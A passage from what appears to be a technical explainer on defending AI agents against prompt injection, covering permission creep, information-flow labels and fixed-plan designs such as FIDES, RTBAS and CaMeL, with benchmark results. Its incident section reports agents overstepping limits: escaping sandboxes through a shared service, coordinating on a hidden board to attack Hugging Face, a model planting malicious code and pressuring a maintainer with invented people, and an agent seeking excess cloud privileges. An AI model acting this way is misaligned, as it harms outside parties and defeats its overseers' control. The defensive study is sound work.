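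Ana could split the last task between two sessions. The first would read the notes and tell her which file Bob seems to want, but would have no way to send anything. She would check the file name and give it to the second session, which would send the file without opening the notes. This works only if nothing but the file name passes to the second session, because a full summary could carry the planted line with it. The split also means Ana has to do some of the work she wanted to hand over.

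An operator could instead give the assistant every permission at the start, then block it from sending anything once it has read both a private file and text from a stranger. This resembles Schneider's rule against sending email after reading a secret file, and a monitor can enforce it by tracking only whether each of the two has been read. But an assistant that handles correspondence would meet both conditions almost immediately and could then no longer send replies.

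Willison was concerned that Meta's rule lets an agent read untrusted content and act as long as it has no private data, because such an agent can still do damage. For example, a hijacked hotel-booking agent could reserve fifty rooms. Removing a power prevents the harms that depend on it, so operators should choose which power to remove based on the harm they most want to avoid.

### Why permissions grow

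People loosen narrow limits because the limits interrupt them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. Allowing Python is hardly narrower than allowing any shell command, because a Python program can do almost anything that a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

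A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Commands that run without approval have whatever access the user has, unless a sandbox is switched on to limit what they can reach.

Approval also gives little protection to people who leave it on. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most were probably for harmless commands, but Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to support replacing most prompts with an automatic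 check, but neither fact easily explains why the refusal rate fell during a session.

Users were much pickier about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. Ana might therefore be more careful if she is asked one question that shows her the file and its recipient than if she is asked to approve every step.

Agents can also ask for more access than they need. An Anthropic employee wanted read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, anyone who later hijacked an agent using that role would have had the same control.

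### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, UK AISI and Anthropic all disclosed that agents in their tests had acted on real outside systems. The agents did so on their own initiative and without authorisation, not because of prompt injections, but the incidents are still relevant because a sandbox should contain an agent whatever causes it to misbehave. In the hacking tests, the organisations had reduced or switched off safeguards that released models normally have, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would behave this way.

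OpenAI had meant to keep many of its test agents off the internet and apart from one another. But their sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service had internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used the service to post messages to one another and to reach the internet. The first message appeared on May 12, and an agent got online on May 26.

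An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a service outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the hacking tests. By July 8 the agents had restored both the board and their internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises examining the incident for METR, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and 54 days after the first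 unintended internet access.

Like Hardy's compiler, the package service acted for agents using permissions that the agents did not have. Confining each agent separately could not work while they all shared a service with more access than any of them. A person watching outgoing connections in real time might have caught the problem in May, if the warning had reached someone who could stop the tests.

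The incident resembled prompt injection in one respect, because some agents adopted goals from other agents' messages without questioning them. One agent held back from an action on Hugging Face's systems that it considered unauthorised, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. An attacker who planted an instruction with one such agent might get it passed on to many.

### An open network and a closed one that wasn't

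UK AISI's sandbox, by contrast, worked as intended. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. However, the institute had left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs.

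The most serious incident, which Järviniemi and colleagues later investigated, was Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project. The model invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. Although nobody had injected the model, it also tried to inject other people's AI tools by leaving instructions for them to follow.

The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. It acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The sandbox protected the institute throughout, but the people its agents could reach had no comparable protection. Mythos 5 needed no private data to do any of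 this, which supports Willison's reservation about the Rule of Two.

In four Anthropic tests, all built by one partner, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about the number of incidents, but a search months later can't stop an agent. Testing the connection before each run might have prevented all four.

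The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were milder. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal. A list of permitted sites doesn't control what an agent does on them, so an agent that needs the live web could still submit a form it shouldn't on a site it is allowed to visit.

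### What changed afterwards

OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its agents' written reasoning. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

After pausing its riskiest hacking tests, UK AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, that it had completed the first phase of its changes and could resume most evaluations. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which hacking tests previously had by default, and finer controls limit which parts of the network the agent can reach. New monitoring covers each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the test's scope. The institute also checks that a task can be solved in the intended way, because some of the July prompts had wrongly led agents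 to believe that it couldn't. UK AISI (2026) later wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection has not kept up with what agents can do, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. The second claim is slightly too strong, because a working network rule will stop an upload even if nobody is watching. But Anthropic's staff believed they had such a rule in January, and they didn't find out about all the times they had no working rule until August.

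Ana's company would need to monitor its sandbox too. Codex can record every connection its proxy allows or refuses. A refused upload to an unknown website may be the first sign that an assistant has followed a planted instruction.

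## How does tracking the origin of data stop a hijacked call?

Ana's written rules can distinguish Bob's address from a stranger's, but they don't account for where a file name or an address came from. Information-flow control tracks this by attaching a label to each piece of data, carrying the label along as the agent uses the data, and checking the label before a tool call runs.

### Labels and how they combine

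The rule for combining labels goes back to Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which arranged security classes in a lattice, a set of labels ordered by how restrictive they are. Any two labels in a lattice have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data made from two sources gets the join of their labels.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to AI agents. A simple version of their label is a pair (t, R), where t is either trusted or untrusted and R is the set of people permitted to read the data. The join of two such labels is

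(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where t₁ ⊔ t₂ is trusted only if t₁ and t₂ both are. One untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result.

When a model writes a tool call, nobody can say precisely which parts of its context it drew on. The system therefore gives the call the join of the labels on everything in the context. Ordinary code then checks that label, (t, R), before the call runs. If C is the set of people who will receive the data, a strict policy requires

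t = trusted and C ⊆ R

The trust check stops untrusted text from steering the agent's actions, and the readers check stops data from reaching people who aren't allowed to see it.

In Ana's case, suppose everyone at the meeting (Ana, Bob and Carla) may read the notes, and Ana, Bob and Dev may read the budget. The notes are untrusted because Ana can't vouch for everything in them. Her assistant opens the notes and the budget.

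| Item | Trust | Permitted readers | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted | Anyone | |
| Meeting notes | Untrusted | Ana, Bob, Carla | |
| Budget spreadsheet | Trusted | Ana, Bob, Dev | |
| Combined context | Untrusted | Ana, Bob | |
| Email to the stranger | Untrusted | Ana, Bob | Fails both |
| Email to Bob | Untrusted | Ana, Bob | Passes on readers, fails on trust |

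The checks stop the leak even if nobody notices the planted line. They also work if the line claims that the stranger's address is Bob's new one, because that address is still not among the permitted readers. An input filter or a reasoning monitor could miss that lie.

### One untrusted document affects every later call

The policy also blocks the email Ana wanted. Once the assistant has read the notes, everything it writes counts as untrusted, an effect security researchers call label creep. For the rest of the session, it can't send Bob his file, pay a bill or change the calendar.

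The readers check alone distinguishes the two emails, but Costa and colleagues point out that it only limits what a hijacked agent can leak. If Ana's company dropped the trust check, the planted line could still make the assistant delete a folder or send Bob any other file he is allowed to read.

To measure how much label creep reduces task completion, the researchers added labels and checks to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o and gave it AgentDojo's tasks with no attacks. The share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking, from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack and from 75.0% to 37.0% in the office workspace. The share hardly changed for travel tasks, because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked.

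### Keeping the notes out of the planner's context

The researchers' own system, FIDES, tries to avoid label creep by controlling what reaches the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than the context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the context keeps its label. It works field by field, so an email's body can go into a variable while a trustworthy timestamp stays visible.

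A separate model with no tools can read the variables and answer questions about them. FIDES stores its answers in new variables, which inherit the labels of the text it read. This division of labour comes from Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern of 2023. With it, Ana's request could go like this:

1. The planner calls the tool that reads the notes. FIDES stores the text as `notes_1` and labels it untrusted.
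2. The planner asks the isolated model which file Bob wants according to `notes_1`. The file name goes into `answer_1`, also untrusted.
3. The planner requests the file named in `answer_1`. FIDES fills in the name as the call runs and stores the contents as `file_1`.
4. The planner asks to email `file_1` to Bob, at the address in Ana's contacts.

The planner decided to send an email and chose the recipient without reading the notes, so both choices are trusted. A policy can require both to be trusted while allowing an untrusted attachment. The planted line then can't change the recipient, because the only model that reads it can't choose one.

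A line in the notes can still change which file is fetched. If it says that Bob wants the payroll, the isolated model may believe it, and step 3 will fetch the payroll. Requiring a trusted attachment would not help, because the budget's file name also comes from the notes, so the rule would block the budget too. Only the readers check remains, and it stops the payroll if Bob isn't among its permitted readers and the policy allows no exceptions.

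### Why a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit

The planner can't plan some requests without learning something from the hidden text. For example, Ana might ask her assistant to arrange another meeting if the notes call for one. If the planner read the notes to find out, its context would become untrusted.

FIDES's design lets the planner ask the isolated model a question that permits only "true" or "false" as an answer. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing anything outside a given format, can enforce this. Let N be the notes and Y the answer. If Y has k possible values, the information it carries about the notes is limited:

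I(N; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ k

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before it arrives, and I(N; Y) is how much the answer reveals about the notes. With two possible answers, the limit is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. An attacker who wrote all of the notes could control whether the planner arranges the meeting, but could not send the planner an instruction to email a stranger.

A choice from a list of eight carries at most three bits, while free text has no fixed limit. FIDES adds an answer's type to its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but reject a sentence from the same source.

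But twenty yes-or-no answers together allow more than a million combinations. Even one answer can matter a great deal if the question is important. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a hotel booked if its rating is above 4, and someone who can plant false reviews may be able to make the answer "true". Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding, and with it the one-bit limit, out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well the limit works in practice.

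### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

With GPT-4o and no label checks, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. Hiding text in variables did not stop every attack because the planner can open them. With the checks on, AgentDojo still recorded three successes, but the researchers concluded that none was a real injection. The benchmark sometimes counts a call as a success even when the policy blocked it.

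The labels gave FIDES some help, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. An operator who doesn't know where attacks will come from has to mark more fields as untrusted, and lose more useful work, or risk missing a source of attacks.

The next table gives the share of tasks the agent completed without attacks when it ran OpenAI's o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o at the time.

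| Workplace | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four workplaces, FIDES's task completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent with the same checks, but 23 points lower than that of an agent with no protection. With GPT-4o, its advantage over the ordinary agent with checks was only 8 points, partly because GPT-4o often confused variable names. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but they still won't complete tasks that the policy is meant to block, such as a request to open a file and carry out whatever payment it describes.

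If the labels and the policy are right, FIDES's protection holds however persuasive the planted text is. Costa and colleagues show that it can enforce explicit secrecy, so the agent can't directly copy secret data to somewhere the policy forbids. An outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent makes, as with the meeting time that gave away planned layoffs. Full noninterference would prevent this, but only by blocking nearly every outgoing call after the agent had read a secret. *SPA* (2026), which checks a plan written as a program, addresses part of this problem by including a condition's label in the label of any step that runs only when that condition holds.

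FIDES also doesn't protect the content of an answer. An instruction planted in an email can make the isolated model return an empty summary, and the planner will pass it on.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker plants an instruction to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so marks its context as private, and the policy then blocks the public comment. The sample policy for comments checks only for private data, so the attacker could still get the agent to post something rude.

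If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats that tool as trusted and public. This is risky because one forgotten label would let untrusted text through both checks. Microsoft has asked users whether the default should be stricter.

### Removing what the next call doesn't need

A model seldom needs its whole history to choose the next call. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues used this fact in a method called permissive label propagation. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a smaller set of messages that produces a response about as good as the full context would. The model then answers again from those messages alone, and the answer gets only their labels. The search takes many extra model calls. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at 16 to 64 for an optimised version using a lattice with four to six levels.

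Their system, RTBAS, replaces the search with a single screening step before each action.

1. A screener marks the parts of the history that the next action seems to depend on.
2. The system computes the join of those parts' labels.
3. It removes every part of the history whose label is more restrictive than that join.
4. The agent's model writes the tool call from what is left.
5. Code compares the call's label with the tool's policy, and asks the user if the call breaks it.

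If Ana's next request is to book a train, the screener should mark the notes as irrelevant. The system then removes them, and the booking counts as trusted. The assistant does need the notes for Bob's file, so RTBAS has to ask Ana.

The screener can make mistakes without breaking the protection, because the model still can't read untrusted text and then write a call that counts as trusted. If the screener marks too much, the user gets needless questions, and if it marks too little, the model lacks something it needs. Planted text might influence what the screener marks, but two levels of trust and two of secrecy allow only four joins, so the text can pass on at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per action this way.

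Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent and two alternative screeners, a language model and a small neural network that used attention values. RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy, but it didn't track one attack because the text containing it was labeled as the user's own. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the language model and 7.4% with the network. Results were much worse on the Slack tasks, where the agent completed only 22% and 33%, respectively. These figures assume that the user refuses every request for approval, so the agent would complete more tasks if the user approved the legitimate calls.

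In a separate set of 37 tests for accidental leaks, the version with the language model asked for needless confirmation in 3, compared with 11 for a system that asked before every call. On average, screening roughly doubled the time and cost of AgentDojo's banking tasks, from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds and from 1.5 to 3.2 cents.

### Labels built into a programming language

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) has the agent write short Haskell programs instead of making separate tool calls. Haskell's type checker examines each program before it runs and rejects any that would do something its type doesn't allow.

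In one of their examples, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from a specific database. The researchers defined a type for trusted entries that only the database function can produce, and the function that writes to the file accepts nothing else. The agent can sort and filter the entries, but it can't invent one. In 100 tasks, none of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI (a publication's identifier). An agent with an ordinary web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

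Zhou and colleagues use LIO, an existing Haskell library, for information-flow control. LIO raises a program's label whenever the program reads data with a more restrictive label. An agent that needs information from the notes can start a sub-agent in an isolated block to read them. The result comes back sealed and labelled, and the main agent can pass it to a tool without opening it. Unlike FIDES's isolated model, the sub-agent can use tools, because the label it acquires by reading the notes limits which calls it may make.

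The researchers prove that any property the type system enforces for all ordinary programs still holds when those programs call agents, provided that every program an agent writes passes the type checker first. The proof takes the tools and their labels as given, so it doesn't rule out a policy that permits the wrong thing.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four recent models: Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.4. With policies on, it completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, and without policies it completed 14 to 18. But all four models resisted every attack even without policies, so the standard test could not show whether the policies added any protection.

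The researchers therefore assumed that the injection had worked, and replaced a sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's whenever it received text containing an attack. None of the 735 attempts against each model succeeded with policies on, compared with 16% to 42%, depending on the model, with policies off. This is better evidence for a guarantee than the usual attack success rate because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker was. But the policies also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agents completed under these attacks, from 67%–76% to 40%–48%.

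### Estimating influence from a log

FIDES, RTBAS and the Haskell system control what a model reads, so they can guarantee that certain data did not directly shape a call. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool for estimating which data did. It examines the log of a finished run, including the agent's written reasoning, and looks for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive calls, starting with the evidence that takes the least work to check.

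1. It searches the call for a random code that it had attached to the source text.
2. It compares the wording. It finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 is normally enough to count as a match.
3. It compares the meaning, using numerical representations of the two texts. It does this for the whole source and then for sections of it, since a planted line may be a tiny part of a long page.
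4. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call.

The last step tests for almost exactly what defines a hijack. Guan and colleagues measured influence by running a model dozens of times, but NeuroTaint relies on another model's prediction and stated confidence instead of rerunning the agent. The check therefore uses only 457 tokens on average, but its result is an informed guess.

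Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sensitive call. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 (6.5%) and raised false alarms on 16 of the other 200 (8%). It found 37 of the 40 cases in which the source changed what the agent did but left no recognisable text in the call. The audit added 0.25 seconds per unit of execution.

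The false-alarm rate may be too favourable. The researchers normally required a similarity of 0.60 to count two texts as matching in meaning, but required 0.95 under the policies for safe control cases. An investigator with a real log wouldn't know in advance which runs were safe.

The paper also reports that "FIDES" missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms on the same benchmark. Here "FIDES" means a detector that mostly checks the log for a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive call, not the planner that hides text and blocks calls. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the planner protects an agent.

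When Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the expected flows. Some of the others probably never happened, because a stronger model may refuse to follow the planted text and never make the call. The benchmark labels each scenario with the flows it was designed to produce, so the score doesn't distinguish flows that never happened from flows that NeuroTaint missed.

The notes are supposed to influence which file Bob gets, so even a correct finding of influence doesn't prove a hijack. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced a decision from the evidence that supports it. If Ana's assistant has already emailed the stranger, NeuroTaint could trace the address to the notes, but somebody would still have to find out whether Bob had really changed his address.

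### Who may release labelled data

So far, Bob has been allowed to read the budget, but people often email a file because the recipient can't open it yet. If only Ana and Dev may read the budget, the readers check blocks the email to Bob even though Ana asked for it. Somebody has to deliberately release the file to him, which computer scientists call declassification. The corresponding decision to treat untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement.

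The labels would be useless if a model that had read the notes could make these decisions, because an attacker could use the planted line to request the file's release. Robust declassification requires that untrusted data not influence the decision. Costa and colleagues used a version of this rule for email in their tests. An email that fails the readers check may still go out if the planner requested it in a trusted context, on the assumption that the user meant to share the data.

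That assumption is unsafe for Ana's request, because she authorised sending Bob a file but not whichever file the notes might name. Under FIDES, the planner can decide to email Bob without reading the notes, so its context stays trusted. But the rule ignores the labels on the call's arguments, and the notes determine which file the call attaches. If the planted line names the payroll, the email would go out despite the payroll's label.

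It would be safer to ask Ana about the particular email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, an agent that receives the policies with its tool descriptions and tries to avoid calls that would need approval when it plans. It can ask the user to endorse a hidden text before the planner opens it. For private data, it asks for approval of a single call instead of releasing the data for general use, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. Ana's approval of one email to Bob then wouldn't permit the assistant to send the budget to anyone else.

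Ana can reasonably make that decision about her own budget, but her company may want someone else to approve any release of the payroll. An operator can also authorise some exceptions in advance, such as accepting yes-or-no answers from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues also mention marking a document as trusted once an injection classifier has passed it. That would replace the guarantee with an estimate, because every attack the classifier missed would enter the planner's context labelled as trusted.

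Any system that relies on approval also has to give the user enough information to decide. Microsoft's version shows which tool the agent wanted to use and which label caused the block, which the company acknowledges is coarse. Ana would need to see the file, the recipient, and the fact that the file name came from the notes.

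## What is gained by fixing the plan before reading untrusted data?

FIDES hides the notes from the planner, but the planner still chooses one call at a time. An agent can instead fix the whole sequence of calls before it opens anything. Suppose Ana's assistant decides from her request alone to read the notes, fetch one file and send one email. The planted line can't add a second email or delete a folder, because the list of calls is fixed before any model reads the line.

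### Willison's two models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between a privileged model that calls the tools and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. FIDES later adopted this split.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

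It also had a gap, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their version of Ana's request, the notes contain both Bob's email address and the name of the file. The quarantined model has to extract both from the notes, and a line planted in them can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then makes exactly the calls the user wanted, but sends the file to the attacker.

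### CaMeL on Ana's request

Their own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by checking the arguments of each call. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. If Ana had no address for Bob, the program might look like this:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
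file_name = ask_isolated_model("Which file did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_isolated_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file = fetch_file(file_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

1. The privileged model writes all five lines from Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. The isolated model answers the two questions in a required format, such as an email address. It can give a false answer, but it can't add a line to the program.
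4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value made from other values keeps a link to their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool.

CaMeL's developers call the records capabilities, although they are closer to the labels in FIDES than to Hardy's tokens. By the last line of the program, they might look like this:

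| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The meeting notes | Ana, Bob, Carla |
| `file_name` | The isolated model, reading `notes` | Ana, Bob, Carla |
| `address` | The isolated model, reading `notes` | Ana, Bob, Carla |
| `file` | Ana's drive, found with `file_name` | Ana, Bob, Dev |

If the planted line has set `address` to the stranger's address, the program still runs unchanged to its last line. The policy for `send_email` might require an address that Ana supplied or already had in her contacts. The stranger's address came from the notes, so the interpreter pauses for her approval. It would also pause for Bob's real address if that came from the notes, because the record shows where an address came from but not whose it is. If Bob is in Ana's contacts, the program can look him up there and send the email without pausing.

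The quarantined model's job is easier than planning, so a small model on Ana's computer could do it. The company that supplies the privileged model would then never see her notes. Somebody still has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, which CaMeL's developers acknowledge is a burden.

### What CaMeL stopped and what it cost

In the version of the paper that Willison quoted in April 2025, CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Other teams have since run the released code, and their results support the security claim but show that using CaMeL greatly reduces the number of tasks agents complete.

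*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run on the full benchmark in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, while Progent and the paper's own system each completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their set-up, which may account for some of the difference. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task.

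Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of the fixed plan from that of the argument checks. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, with the checks off and then on. Some attacked runs did not finish, so the last column covers only those that did.

| Argument checks | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
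| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The checks stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needs a call that a plan for the user's task would not normally contain, such as a payment when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. Fixing the plan should stop these attacks by itself. In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contains every call the attacker needs, yet only three attacks in 282 runs succeeded with the checks off. Fixing the plan can't explain why so few succeeded. The models probably resisted the benchmark's attacks, and more persuasive attacks might succeed more often.

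Garby and colleagues did not include an undefended agent, so their table doesn't show how much the fixed plan reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with an undefended agent on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Argument checks were off, and a lead agent delegated work to four others. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners seem to lose less, but still a substantial amount.

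### Where the separation leaks

CaMeL's protection depends on accurate records, and Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter sometimes gets them wrong. If a program inserts an untrusted value into longer text, the result can be recorded as trusted. The interpreter can also miss that an unchanged value reveals a secret. Suppose a program proposes a meeting at ten and changes the time to eleven only if no layoffs are planned. If layoffs are planned, the time stays at ten and is still recorded as public, even though it reveals the layoffs.

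Such errors are harder to exploit because an attacker doesn't write the program, but they leave CaMeL without the kind of proof that would suit its design. Garby and colleagues therefore built a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its interpreter tracks these influences correctly.

Delegating work to another agent gives untrusted text another way into the plan. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites, and one site contained an instruction to send a link to somebody else. The lead agent's program copied the site's text into its request to a messaging agent. That agent also ran CaMeL, but it treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the extra message to its plan.

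The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of stored values. The second agent's planner reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence. The researchers think this may reflect the limits of the benchmark's attacks.

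### Simpler arrangements

An agent with a narrow job may not need a program or an interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Two of the six are Willison's pair of models and CaMeL's generated program, and the other four are simpler.

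| Pattern | How it works | Example | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A support chatbot that links to a customer's last order | The agent can't use a result to decide what to do next |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its calls first, then fills in some of their contents as results arrive | Emailing today's calendar to a named manager | Planted text can still change what the email says |
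| Map-reduce | A separate isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines | Finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounts department | A malicious file can get itself counted as an invoice, and details outside the restricted answers are lost |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's prompt into an action, then deletes the prompt before the model writes its reply | Quoting a car's price to a customer who tries to talk the chatbot into a discount | The reply can't draw on anything else in the prompt, and text in the tool's result can still affect it |

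None of them fits Ana's request perfectly. An action selector couldn't use the notes to find the file. A fixed list of calls would work if she had Bob's address in her contacts, but the notes would still determine which file was attached. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept these limits because they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and choosing restrictions to suit each one.

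### Agents that remember earlier requests

A fixed plan protects a single request, but many assistants keep information from one request for the next. *SPA* gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a planted instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. If Tuesday's planner reads the stored invoice, the planted instruction reaches a model that can choose tool calls.

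SPA stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of the result. The description gives the result's format, what it represents, why the earlier plan needed it and which request produced it. The earlier planner wrote its part of the description before any tool ran, so the invoice couldn't influence the wording. Tuesday's plan can refer to the stored invoice, but SPA fills in the account number only when the plan runs, and the number keeps its original label. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan before it starts.

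If a plan is rejected, the request ends and the planner cannot try again. This is stricter than CaMeL, which lets the privileged model retry after an error. Garby and colleagues point out that each retry can reveal whether a policy blocked the previous attempt, so repeated attempts could leak a secret one bit at a time.

To test the memory, SPA's developers split AgentDojo's tasks into sequences of two to five requests and ran them with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano.

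| Version | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees descriptions only, label checks on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

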